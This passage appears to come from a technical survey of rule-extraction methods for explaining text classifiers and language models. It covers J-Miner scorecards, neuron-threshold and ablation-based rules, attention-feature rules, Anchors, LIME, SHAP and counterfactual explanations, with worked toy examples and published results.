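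The appendices give no coverage or precision for individual rules. The 3% minimum applies to variables, and a column headed "Cover" in one table measures how often errors in the variables are too small to change a scorecard's verdict. A Boolean rule as a whole covers every text, because texts that fail it are also assigned a class. But if the rule were split at each "or", every part could have its own counts, like the 32/32 beside *circuit* in the newsgroup list. Without these counts, a reader can't tell whether one part accounts for nearly all the texts that satisfy the rule.

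### Following the classifier into its mistakes

Across the six test sets, the classifiers mislabeled 281 texts. The scorecards gave the same wrong label on 186 of them (66.2%), and the sums over words did so on 143 (50.9%). Agreement on these errors is better evidence than overall agreement that the variables track something in the classifier, because a rule that had only learned the task well would tend to label these texts correctly.

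The figure is still low for anyone who wants to use the rules to find the classifiers' mistakes. By the published counts, the scorecards agree with the classifiers on about 90% of the texts that the classifiers get right, so they are less faithful on the mistakes, which matter most to such a reader. When the researchers refitted the weights to the true labels, keeping the same 16 variables, the scorecards reproduced 179 of the 281 mistakes. Fitting the weights to the classifiers' predictions reproduced only seven more. One likely reason is that three quarters of the texts used to fit the rules were the classifiers' own training texts, on which the classifiers probably made few mistakes.

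### What a variable called "hate" means

The tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" activates the variables *bad*, *worse* and *amazing*, although only *bad* appears in the text. *Amazing* comes from the token *soooo*, where the network seems to have detected emphasis. In the scorecard, *amazing* counts towards a positive classification, but *bad* and *worse* outweigh it.

Activations like that of *amazing* are typical. On average, an active variable's name occurs in the text only 9.8% of the time, ranging from 1.5% for toxicity to 27.0% for formality. These figures may be slightly high because the researchers counted any matching string of letters, so *hate* would match *whatever*. When they refitted the scorecards using only activations without a matching word, mean fidelity hardly changed (88.6%). Using only activations with a matching word, it fell to 63.3%, below the result for plain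 words.

"*Hate* is active" therefore means that the lens ranked *hate* among its top three words somewhere in the text. In one toxic comment, it did so at the words *dark* and *shameless*. "Not *hate*" means only that *hate* never reached the top three. A reader who takes the names literally will think a rule is about hatred when the network may be responding to contempt, swearing or emphasis.

High fidelity doesn't show that a variable's name is right, because renaming the variable leaves every prediction of the rule unchanged. To compare lenses, the researchers also read the hidden states directly on four tasks, without the conversion by *J*. Only 24 of the 64 variables selected this way had complete English words as names. The other names were fragments such as *pekt* and *lessly*, or tokens in Arabic and other scripts. Yet the scorecards built on these variables had slightly higher fidelity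 than those built with *J*, 90.8% against 89.9%. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break hidden states down into a few active components, have no names, and their fidelity was 91.7%.

Some variables may also represent the classifier's verdict under another name. The classifier's instructions, including the two labels, come before the text, so the network can start computing a verdict while it processes the text. J-Miner excludes *toxic* and *positive* as variable names, but near-synonyms remain. The variables don't take the predicted class as an input, unlike the gradient signs in the newsgroup rules. The researchers also ran two checks relevant to this concern.

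One check concerned timing. At layer 14, the hidden state at the position where the classifier gives its answer agreed with the final toxicity verdict on only 55.8% of texts, but a scorecard built from the text's tokens at that layer alone reached 89.0%. So the rules are not copying a finished answer from that position. However, this check can't rule out that they copy an early verdict held in the states for the text itself. The other check excluded all readings from the text's last token, which lowered fidelity for toxicity from 90.5% to 85.5%. Excluding only sentence-ending punctuation had about the same effect. A full stop isn't toxic, so the readings there must summarize the preceding text, either as evidence or as something close to a conclusion. Fidelity was still 84.7% without any tokens that lack a letter or digit, so most of it does not depend on these readings.

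### Deleting the words behind a variable

A more direct check is to change the text and see whether the classifier's output changes as the scorecard implies. For each test text, the researchers took the active variable that contributed most to the score and found the words where the lens had detected it. They noted which way the classifier's output should move without those words, then deleted them. For comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words from the same text.

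Deleting *dark* and *shameless* from the comment switched off *hate* and three other variables. The classifier's margin, its score for toxic minus its score for harmless, fell from 7.00 to -6.13. Deleting *won* and *best* from the same comment did not change the verdict.

| Task | Output moved as predicted, chosen words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Tweet sentiment | 55.6% | 46.8% |
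| Formality | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| Film reviews | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| Toxicity | 59.4% | 37.9% |
| Sarcasm | 68.4% | 61.7% |

The chosen words did better than randomly deleted ones on every task, by 12.5 points on average, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the six differences. But the prediction was right only 61% of the time on average, and barely more than half the time for film reviews. Random deletion is also a weak baseline because it often removes words like *the*. Deleting the most emotional words might beat it too. The test also left out more than a third of the texts, mostly because they had no active variable or too many words to delete. Since one deletion can switch off several variables, the result is better evidence for the choice of words than for the role of any one variable.

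### Running the rules without the classifier

Computing the internal variables requires running the classifier, which also produces its own classification. To use the rules without the classifier, the researchers trained a much smaller network, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text. They then applied the unchanged scorecard to the predicted variables.

This text reader got all 16 variables right for only 18.4% of texts, and it got 3.7 wrong on average. Yet its verdicts agreed with the classifier's 91.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the scorecard with the true variables. A second reader, which was also trained on the classifier's verdicts, made more errors on the variables but agreed with the classifier 93.3% of the time.

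The reason is that when the first reader's errors changed the score, 86.1% of the time they moved it towards the class that the classifier had chosen. For the *twilight* tweet, it missed *amazing* and switched on seven extra negative variables, so the score went from -2.3 to -8.8. A small network that recognises a tweet as negative can set the negative variables without identifying which of them the classifier would have activated.

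On the sarcasm task, the second reader raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3%, but its F-score for the variables themselves was only 0.36. The reasons it lists are therefore mostly not the ones found in the classifier. A third small network, which learned to predict the verdict directly without variables or a scorecard, agreed with the classifier 92.8% of the time. The differences between it and the second reader were not significant on any task, so the scorecard caused no detectable loss in performance. But anyone who uses such a reader to explain the classifier needs to check the variables separately from the verdicts.

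### Thresholds on single neurons

J-Miner takes its variables from a vocabulary, so they already have names. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) choose single neurons first and look for names afterwards. Their text classifier is DistilBERT, a six-layer language model with 66 million parameters, fine-tuned to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness.

For each neuron, class and layer, the method finds the threshold that best separates the class from the other tweets. It measures this separation by "purity", the share of the class's tweets that activate the neuron at or above the threshold plus the share of other tweets that activate it below the threshold. A useless neuron scores about 1 and a perfect one scores 2. The method keeps the 15 neurons with the highest purity for each class. Each tweet in the class then gives a pattern of 15 conditions, such as "neuron 1 is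 above its threshold, neuron 2 is not", and the rule for the class joins all the different patterns with "or". A decision tree shortens the patterns to about five conditions each.

At the last layer, the rules matched the true labels on 80.58% of test tweets, and the network on 80.59%. This similar accuracy is weak evidence that the rules agree with the network, because two classifiers that are each wrong on about 19% of tweets could disagree on anywhere from almost none to 39% of them. Geng and colleagues don't report fidelity for this task. They also describe the classes as labels in their published code, so they may have fitted the rules to the true emotions instead of the network's predictions.

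Accuracy also depends heavily on the layer. The rules reach 38.9% at the first layer, 66.9% at the fourth and 78.9% at the fifth. By the last layer the network has nearly finished its computation, and neurons there with a purity above 1.8 can almost identify the class on their own. J-Miner's rules lose much less accuracy when they use only an earlier layer.

Geng and colleagues mask one word of a tweet at a time to find out what the neurons respond to. If masking a word makes a pattern fail, they attach that word to the pattern, along with its rough position, such as "near the end" or "after the verb". At the first layer, the attached words are mostly function words like *the* and *of*. At the last layer, the leading sadness rule has *sad*, *lost*, *depression* and *nightmare*.

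Some of these names are well supported. Masking *sad* near the end of a tweet switched off one sadness neuron in 21 of 27 cases. Others, such as *heyday* for two joy neurons at the fifth layer, rest on a single tweet and so have the same weakness as a 3/3 rule. Masking one word at a time can also miss a word when another word in the tweet keeps the neuron active. Replacing the neurons with keywords loses much of the rules' accuracy. For sadness, the keyword rules have an F-score of 0.50, which is better than the 0.30 of a standard emotion dictionary but far too low to replace the 114 patterns that match the network's accuracy. Those patterns are unreadable because they are conditions on numbered neurons.

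### Switching neurons off

A neuron may be active whenever the network predicts sadness and still have no influence on the prediction. Testing for influence requires an intervention, such as ablation, which replaces the neuron's value with a neutral one and runs the network again. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, build their rules around this test. Their method, MechaRule, explains when a neuron influences the prediction rather than why the network chose a class.

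MechaRule starts from a task, such as arithmetic, that a language model gets right on some inputs and wrong on others. It collects readable conditions like "the first number is divisible by 3", many of them suggested by another language model, and learns rules that separate successes from failures. These rules guide the search for influential neurons. Testing every neuron separately would be slow, so MechaRule ablates a large group together and splits it only if the group might flip at least a fifth of the answers. For each neuron it finds, it learns a new rule that predicts which answers will flip when that neuron is ablated.

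The search used about 2% of the ablations needed to test every candidate. It found 129 of the 133 neurons with the strongest effects, but only 791 of the 1,198 that passed the threshold. It can miss a neuron whose effect is hidden when the whole group is off. The researchers located 1,749 neurons across three models, using arithmetic and attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. For 399 of them, or 23%, the rule predicted flips well on held-out inputs, with a correlation of at least 0.7. When the researchers used all the inputs both to choose and to score the rules, 1,210 neurons had a rule that good. This is weaker evidence, because a rule tends to look better on the inputs used to choose it. For harmful answers from the model Qwen2-7B, all 120 located neurons had a good rule when scored this way, but only 49 had one that passed the held-out test.

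Sovrano and colleagues ran a control in which they shuffled the targets before learning the rules that guide the search. The number of well-predicted neurons fell from 399 to 124, which suggests that sensible starting rules help. The results also depend on which neutral value replaces a neuron's own. For Qwen2-7B on arithmetic, 135 neurons had rules when the replacement was the neuron's average value, but only 50 did when it was the nearest value that had actually occurred. Some of the original effects may therefore come from putting the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

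The experiment closest to text classification used HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another without relying on the words they share. The researchers found nothing reliable when they ablated neurons only while the model wrote its answer, so they also ablated them while it read the input. They then found 23 neurons in Qwen2-7B with rules that worked well on held-out examples. But Qwen2-7B answered only 61.5% of the 1,024 examples correctly, and one of the other two models answered none correctly, so these rules describe models that could hardly do the task.

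### Rules for attention features

The remaining approach extracts rules from the network's weights. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) study attention, the part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. They use sparse autoencoders to break the states before and after attention into features, then look for the input features that activate a given output feature.

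Each rule depends on two numbers from the weights. One measures how strongly a feature at the current token attends to a feature at an earlier token, and the other measures how much that earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature. If both are high, the result is a rule such as "*if* … *then*", which holds when the first word appears anywhere before the second. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram, but unlike UNRAVEL's skipgrams, it allows any number of words in between.

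If the earlier feature draws attention but lowers the output, it gives an absence rule. In the paper's example, a Canadian city followed by *speaks* favours *English* as the next word, but *Montreal* counts against it. A token's attention weights always add up to one, so attention to *Montreal* also reduces attention to other cities. When some words raise the output and others lower it, the outcome can depend on how often each word occurs, which gives a counting rule. People usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly, and they can easily miss absence rules that way because these rules keep the feature off. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, more than a quarter of the first layer's features had an absence rule.

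The researchers tested the skip-gram rules by using them to predict whether a feature would be active in a passage. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. However, the test was easy because it compared the 100 passages with the highest activation to 100 with none, leaving out the weak activations that a rule is most likely to get wrong. The scoring also gave a precision of 1 to a set of rules that never predicted activation.

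The names given to conditions are more reliable here than in J-Miner, at least in the first layer, where the input to attention corresponds directly to the tokens of the text, so a condition on *if* concerns the word *if*. In higher layers, the conditions are features built from other features, the rules fit less well, and tracing them back to words requires chaining rules through every layer below. The chain also has gaps, because GPT-2 has other processing steps between its attention layers that these rules don't describe. Friedman and colleagues explain single features of a model that predicts the next word, and nobody could yet assemble a classifier's decision from such rules.

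## Rules that explain a single prediction

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a single prediction with a rule built from that one document. Someone who wants to know why the network put a particular post in medicine has little use for a list of nineteen rules, especially if none of them matches the post. The rule in *Anchors* is a small set of the document's own words, called an anchor. As long as those words stay in place, the network almost always repeats its prediction, even when other words change. For an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of reviews, the anchor for "This movie is not bad" is the pair *not* and *bad*. Like TREPAN, the method needs only the network's predictions.

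### Keeping some words and replacing others

To test whether a set of words is enough to preserve a prediction, Anchors makes altered copies of the document. It keeps the chosen words, replaces some of the others at random, and runs the network on each copy. The share of copies that get the original prediction is the set's perturbation precision. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely to be picked. Their published software uses a simpler method by default, replacing each word outside the set with the placeholder UNK, for "unknown", with a probability of one half.

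Take a toy classifier that predicts positive if a sentence contains both *not* and *bad*, and negative otherwise. Here are four altered copies of "This movie is not bad":

| Words kept | Altered copy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| bad | This UNK is UNK bad | negative |
| bad | UNK movie is not bad | positive |
| not, bad | UNK UNK is not bad | positive |
| not, bad | This movie UNK not bad | positive |

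If Anchors keeps only *bad*, the prediction stays positive in the half of the copies that retain *not*, so the perturbation precision is 0.5. Keeping only *not* also gives 0.5. Keeping only *this*, *movie* or *is* gives 0.25, because *not* and *bad* must both remain by chance. Keeping both *not* and *bad* gives 1.

Keeping every word in the sentence also gives 1, but that explains nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the anchor with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough:

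```
prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) )    for copies z that keep the words in A
cov(A)  = P( z contains A )   for copies z with no protected words

maximise cov(A)  subject to  P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ
```

Here *x* is the document, *f* is the network, *A* is the set of words, and the threshold τ is 0.95. The outer probability is needed because the method can only estimate precision from a limited number of copies. With δ at 0.05, the method must establish with 95% confidence that the true perturbation precision is at least 0.95.

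### Searching with as few copies as possible

A sentence with 20 different words has over a million possible sets of words to keep. Anchors starts with no words and adds one at a time. At each step it retains the ten most precise sets, so one poor early choice doesn't decide the result. In the toy example, *not* and *bad* are the most precise single words after the first step, and together they reach the threshold at the second.

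The network must run once for each altered copy, so testing every candidate on the same number of copies would waste many runs on unpromising words. Anchors decides which candidate to test next using KL-LUCB, a procedure that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It comes from the study of "multi-armed bandits", in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Here, each candidate set is a machine, each altered copy is a play, and the machine pays out if the prediction stays the same.

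KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. The version that looks for a single best candidate repeatedly picks the one with the highest average so far and, from the rest, the one with the highest upper limit, then tests one new copy of each. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first's lower limit. A word like *this* is soon ruled out, and the tolerance of 0.1 lets the search stop even when two candidates are tied, as *not* and *bad* are.

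Anchors then tests more copies of a promising candidate until the whole interval for its precision lies above or below 0.95. Even a candidate that never fails needs at least 59 copies, because one with a true precision of 0.95 would pass 58 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. A candidate whose precision is very close to 0.95 can need far more.

Ribeiro and colleagues generated their explanations in seconds or minutes, but the search takes longer with larger networks. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports an average of 513 seconds to explain each film-review sentiment prediction by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. To save time, the paper's method stores an intermediate rule, with a precision of about 0.8, whenever it explains a review from scratch. For a new review, it retrieves the rule from the most similar stored review and swaps each of its words for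 the closest one in the new text, so that *best* might become *nice*. It then adds words to the rule until the precision reaches 0.95.

This cut the average time to 59 seconds and the number of altered copies by 87%. With the smaller model Gemma-2-2B, the method was 4.6 times as fast on film reviews and 2.9 times as fast on news topics. The anchors for Llama grew from 4.3 words to 5.4 on average, since a borrowed word may be unnecessary for the new review. A review's explanation can also depend on which reviews the system explained before it. All these times were measured with δ at 0.6, a lenient setting that, by the formula above, requires only 40% confidence that an anchor is precise enough.

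### Artificial copies and real documents

The 95% precision of the rule "if *not* and *bad* are present, the network predicts positive" comes from variants of one sentence, although the rule reads like one from a rule list. A newsgroup rule's precision is measured on real posts. Two invented networks show how much these two kinds of precision can differ.

| When the network predicts the class | Rule | Perturbation precision | Precision on real documents |
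|---|---|---|---|
| positive, if *good* is present and *not* is absent | good → positive | 100% | 45/100 |
| electronics, if *radio* and *shack* are both present | shack → electronics | 50% | 40/40 |

The document for the first network is "a good cast and a sharp script". Overwriting words with UNK never adds *not*, so the network classifies every copy that keeps *good* as positive. Replacing words with others of the same part of speech wouldn't add *not* either, because the sentence has no adverb to replace. But if 55 of the 100 real reviews containing *good* also contain *not*, the rule that *good* means positive is wrong for most of them.

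For the second network, by contrast, the rule "shack → electronics" is always correct on real posts because *shack* always follows *radio* in them, so a rule learner would accept it. Altered copies that separate the two words show that the network needs both to predict electronics. Perturbation precision is therefore a better measure of what the network responds to, although precision on real documents is more useful for anticipating its prediction for the next post.

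Word order widens the gap. The kept words stay in place in every altered copy of "This movie is not bad", so *not* always comes directly before *bad*. Readers who apply the rule elsewhere will probably just look for the two words, which also appear, in the opposite order, in "bad acting, and not even short".

Ribeiro and colleagues checked anchors against real cases, but only on tabular data about people and loans. Across three data sets and three classifiers, average precision on unseen cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. These results are impressive, but the method made unusually realistic altered copies by filling in the unprotected columns from another real record. It is harder to complete half a sentence with words from another review.

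The choice of replacement for missing words can change the anchor. The documentation of Alibi, a toolbox of explanation methods, includes a review that calls a film "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid". When UNK replaces the missing words, the anchor for the negative prediction is one word from later in the same sentence, *exercise*. Since that word seems unlikely to make a review negative, the classifier probably labels most remnants of the sentence negative, and almost any word could have been the anchor. In another edition of the example, Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, replacing words with similar ones instead of UNK gave a longer anchor for the same prediction.

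Realistic word replacements can still produce odd sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answers questions about a picture, and found that the word *what* was enough to get the answer "dog". One of the altered questions was "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The anchor *what* shows a weakness in the system, though few users would ask that question.

LIME fits a weighted sum of words to a network's predictions on altered copies of a text. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), a language model fills the gaps in these copies with fluent text, and each copy tests one planned change. The researchers conclude that the quality of the copies matters more than the complexity of the model fitted to them. Anchors could use such copies too, but it would then have to run a language model as well as the network.

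### Why the software looks for the shortest anchor

The formula above maximises coverage, but the default software minimises the number of words in the anchor. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) explain in *A Sea of Words* that coverage can require a lot of computation and that a collection of documents is often unavailable when someone wants an explanation. Shorter anchors tend to apply to more documents, so the software uses length as a substitute for coverage.

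With UNK replacement, an anchor's length is an exact substitute for its coverage as Ribeiro and colleagues define it. Each word has a one-half probability of surviving, so a set of *k* word positions survives in 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> of the copies. An anchor consisting of *the* and one consisting of a rare surname both have a coverage of 50%, although in a real collection the first might apply to nearly every document and the second to only one.

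Lopardo and colleagues instead define coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor. In their example, the anchor for a positive restaurant review consists of the words *great*, *not*, *bad* and *fine*, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 12%. Under UNK replacement, any four-word anchor would have a coverage of 6.25%. Readers therefore need to know which definition a coverage figure uses.

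### What Anchors provably selects

Lopardo and colleagues also worked out which words Anchors selects when the classifier is simple enough for the right answer to be known. Their proofs assume that the search tries every possible set of words, and that the classifier takes TF-IDF weights as input, so replacing a word with UNK has the same effect as deleting it.

One of their classifiers predicts positive if a review contains both *very* and *good*. For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. Suppose instead that a review contains *very* *m* times. If Anchors keeps only *good*, the prediction changes only in copies of the review that lose every *very*, which happens with probability 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>.

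| Occurrences of *very* | Perturbation precision of *good* alone | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | very, good |
| 4 | 93.8% | very, good |
| 5 | 96.9% | good |

When a review contains *very* five times, the word disappears from the explanation, even though the classifier still requires it and would label a review with *good* but no *very* negative. Lopardo and colleagues ran the default software 100 times on reviews with four and five occurrences of the word, and its choices mostly followed the predicted pattern. A method that removes all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, would not lose the word in this way. As with RIPPER's lists, a word's absence from the explanation is poor evidence that the network ignores it, especially in a long document that repeats its main terms.

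For linear classifiers, which work like J-Miner's scorecards, the result is more reassuring. Let λ<sub>*j*</sub> be the coefficient of word *j*, *v<sub>j</sub>* its inverse document frequency, *m<sub>j</sub>* the number of times it occurs, and *a<sub>j</sub>* the number of those occurrences that the anchor keeps. An altered copy then contains the word (*m<sub>j</sub>* + *a<sub>j</sub>*)/2 times on average, and for documents with many different words

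```
mean = λ0 + ½ Σ λj vj (mj + aj)
sd   = ½ √( Σ λj² vj² (mj − aj) )

perturbation precision ≈ Φ( mean / sd )
```

where λ0 is a constant and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping one more occurrence of a word raises the average score by half of λ<sub>*j*</sub>*v<sub>j</sub>*. Under this approximation, Anchors takes the words with the highest λ<sub>*j*</sub>*v<sub>j</sub>* first and stops when the precision is high enough. It never includes a word that counts against the prediction.

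Rare words have an advantage because their *v<sub>j</sub>* is higher. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word found in 5% of them has a *v<sub>j</sub>* of about 4, and one found in 37% has about 2. If their coefficients are 1 and 1.5, the products are 4 and 3, so Anchors keeps the rarer word first. It would do so even if the document used the more common word three times, which would make that word contribute more to the total score (9 against 4).

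The software follows this theory only loosely. For a logistic regression model on three collections of reviews, Lopardo and colleagues compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number that appeared in either set. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For reviews where the classifier's confidence was below 75%, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. For neural networks with 3 to 20 layers, they used the gradient in place of λ<sub>*j*</sub> and found similar overlaps, between 0.45 and 0.76 over all reviews.

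When the classifier is confident, its prediction stays the same even if many words are removed. Many different anchors of the same length then pass the threshold, and the software picks among them more or less at random. The exhaustive version, given exact precisions, never selects a word that the classifier ignores, but the default software sometimes does. Before acting on an anchor, it is worth running the search several times to see whether it returns the same words.

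*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if the classifiers that would give both the same prediction and the same explanation for an input are a less complex group than those that would give the same prediction. Less complex roughly means less able to fit random labels. Anchors are not informative when the classifier could be a decision tree of any size, but they are when it is known to be a tree of small depth. The proofs are for tabular data, so they don't settle the case of text, but they suggest that an anchor is more useful to someone who already has reason to think the classifier is fairly simple or stable.

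### From single anchors to a global account

A collection of anchors, one per document, is too long to read. Ribeiro and colleagues shorten it with submodular pick, which selects a fixed number of anchors to cover as many validation cases as possible. "Submodular" means that an anchor adds less coverage when others already cover the same cases. The procedure repeatedly adds the anchor that covers the most new cases. If one anchor covers reviews 1 to 5, another covers 1 to 4 and a third covers 6 and 7, it picks the first and then the third. This method guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage possible with that number of anchors.

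On records of released prisoners, a single anchor covered 4.8% of test cases on average, and ten chosen by submodular pick covered about half. Submodular pick uses real cases to measure coverage but not to recheck precision. An anchor that is precise only on altered copies of one document can therefore become a general rule, especially if it is a very common word, which covers many cases.

This seems to have happened in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, where Sushil and colleagues applied submodular pick to an LSTM trained on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The ten rules that resulted each test for one word:

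| Prediction | Word present |
|---|---|
| negative | *the*, *this*, *just* |
| positive | *a*, *civility*, *of*, *good*, *with*, *no*, *little* |

Only *good* looks like a reason to call a film good. The rule "If *the* is present, negative" may well have been accurate for altered copies of one unfavourable sentence, which stayed negative whichever words Anchors replaced. But it is nearly useless as a description of the network, and it contradicts the rule for *a* in every sentence that contains both words. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts unlikely, because anchors are precise and submodular pick favours anchors that overlap little.

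These ten rules reached a fidelity (F-score) of 70.3%, compared with 80.2% for UNRAVEL's 87 rules. It's hard to say which method is better, because UNRAVEL had more rules with which to describe the network. Submodular pick could also have chosen 87 anchors, so scoring both methods at ten rules and again at 87 would have been fairer. UNRAVEL's conditions can also contain the network's prediction, while the Anchors rules used only the words. The paper doesn't explain how it classified sentences that matched conflicting rules or none, and that choice could affect the score a great deal.

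UNRAVEL's rules are at least easier to relate to film reviews. One rule predicts negative if a question mark contributes strongly to that class, and it is right for 81 of the 82 training sentences it covers. The comparison also covers only single sentences, because Anchors ran out of memory on the hospital notes.

Common words cause trouble in other ways of combining anchors too. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, test each word of each document as a one-word anchor and then rank the words for the whole collection. Ranking by the number of times a word is an anchor favours *the* and *to*, which occur so often that chance alone makes them anchors many times. Ranking by the share of a word's occurrences that are anchors favours words seen only once, such as *narrower* and *mouths* in a collection of toy reviews. Mor and colleagues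 instead compare how common a word is among anchors with how common it is among all other words:

```
score = 2 × (share of anchor occurrences) − (share of other occurrences)
```

If *the* makes up 4% of anchors and 6% of other words, its score is 0.02. If *broke* makes up 3% of anchors and 0.1% of other words, its score is 0.059, so it ranks higher. For toy reviews that a classifier judged not to be spam, the top words under this score included *disappointment*, *broke* and *waste*, but also *not*, *but* and *it*. When Mor and colleagues deleted the top words and measured how far the predicted probability fell, this score did about as well as the plain count, so they prefer it mainly because of the word lists.

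Mor and colleagues also tested some of the top-ranked words on real documents by writing short sentences around them and adding these to every document with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when *usual* replaced *small*. They wrote the sentences by hand and report only eight of them, but the drop occurred across a collection of real reviews. An anchor's 95% precision applies to copies of one document, so it could not have guaranteed this result.

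## Rules compared with other explanations of text models

An anchor lists words that are enough to preserve a prediction. Word scores show which words contributed most to it, and counterfactual explanations show what change to the text would reverse it. Two correct explanations of the same prediction can therefore name different words. Rule lists and surrogate trees describe what the network does across many documents.

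### Word scores from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both score each word of a document by how much its presence affects the network's output. LIME comes from the same three researchers as Anchors. It makes a large number of altered copies of the document, often 1,000 or more. For each copy it picks at random how many different words to delete and which ones, then removes every occurrence of them. It runs the network on the copies and fits a weighted sum of the words to the outputs by minimising

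```
Σ_i  π_i × ( f(x_i) − w_0 − Σ_j w_j z_ij )²
```

Here *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the network's output for copy *i*, and *z<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the copy still contains word *j* and 0 otherwise. The factor π<sub>*i*</sub> is larger for copies closer to the original. The fitted weights *w<sub>j</sub>* are the word scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) showed mathematically in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that these scores are meaningful when the classifier is a linear model or a decision tree.

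SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from an empty text and adds the document's words one at a time, crediting each word with the change in output when it arrives. A word's score is its average credit over every possible order:

```
φ_j = average over all orders of ( f(earlier words and j) − f(earlier words) )
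```

SHAP scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the full text and its output for an empty one, while LIME scores may not. Each SHAP score averages a word's effect on the output over every order in which the words can be added. Ten different words can be added in 3,628,800 orders, so for longer texts the software has to estimate the average. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the text, as LIME does, but weights the copies differently.

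### One review, five explanations

Two simple classifiers predict positive for the review "Not bad, and a good cast". The first predicts positive if a review contains *good*, or both *not* and *bad*. The second, which is unrealistic, requires *good* and at least one of the other two words.

| Explanation | *good*, or both *not* and *bad* | *good*, with *not* or *bad* |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (simplified) | good 0.75, not 0.25, bad 0.25 | good 0.75, not 0.25, bad 0.25 |
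| SHAP | good 0.67, not 0.17, bad 0.17 | good 0.67, not 0.17, bad 0.17 |
| Anchor | good | good and not, or good and bad |
| Smallest deletion that reverses the prediction | good and not, or good and bad | good |
| Global rules for "positive" | good = 1; not = 1 and bad = 1 | good = 1 and not = 1; good = 1 and bad = 1 |

The LIME row treats every combination of kept and deleted words as equally likely and equally important. A word's weight is then the share of copies with the word that are classified as positive, minus the same share for copies without it. The first classifier labels as positive all copies with *good* and a quarter of the copies without it, those that keep both *not* and *bad*, so the weight of *good* is 0.75. For SHAP, the three words can be added in six orders. Adding *good* turns the prediction positive in four of them, and adding *not* and adding *bad* each do so in one.

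The two classifiers get identical scores although they work differently. The first predicts positive whenever *good* appears, but can also do so without it. The second requires *good* and something else. One number per word can't represent how the words combine. The full version of LIME weights the copies unevenly, so its scores would differ slightly between the classifiers, but a reader couldn't tell from them which words were sufficient. A reader can see the difference directly from the anchor and the smallest deletion.

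Scores that depend on a single small change to the input can miss even more. Deleting any one word from the review leaves the first classifier's prediction positive, so a method that deletes words one at a time would give every word a score of zero. Gradients have a similar weakness when a network is so confident that slight changes to the input barely move its output.

Of the explanations in the table, only the global rules describe the classifier on other reviews. They show that *not* and *bad* together lead to a positive prediction, which the anchor *good* doesn't show. But a rule learner would learn this rule only if enough reviews contained both words without *good*.

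### What would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation is an altered text that gets a different prediction, usually the one with the fewest changes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a method for finding such texts for a network that classifies sentences from film reviews. It generates variants of a sentence, keeps those that reverse the prediction, and picks the one with the fewest changed words. If several tie, it picks the one whose internal representation is closest to the original's. It then makes the changes one at a time, always choosing the one that moves the network's score least, so the reader can see where the prediction flips.

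In one favourable sentence about a film "rich with human events", the method changed *bittersweet* to *sappy*, *form* to *link* and *rich* to *unique*, and the network then classified the sentence as negative. The three changes together are enough to reverse the prediction, but this does not show that the network relies on *form*. The altered sentence is also unnatural. The explanation depends on which changes the search allows. A method that only deletes words might find a different set of changes, and in the first toy classifier two equally small sets reverse the prediction.

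### LIME and Anchors on classifiers with known answers

Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, ran LIME and Anchors on classifiers whose important words they knew. They explained only positive predictions and ran each method 100 times per example. The methods agree when the classifier looks for a single word. The methods differ on the first toy classifier above, which comes from the same paper. LIME gives *good* the highest weight and gives *not* and *bad* equal, lower weights, while Anchors returns only *good*. Lopardo and Garreau had expected both methods to highlight all three words, since all three seem important to the decision.

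LIME and Anchors also disagree about repeated words, and this disagreement is harder to defend. Another of their classifiers predicts positive if a review contains both *not* and *bad*, or both *very* and *good*. For a review with all four words, LIME gives them equal weight however often each occurs. Anchors can leave a repeated word out of its rule, as it did with the simpler classifier that required *very* and *good*. When *very* occurs four times, a rule containing only *good* passes with a perturbation precision of 95.3%, partly because copies that lose every *very* are still classified as positive if they keep both *not* and *bad*.

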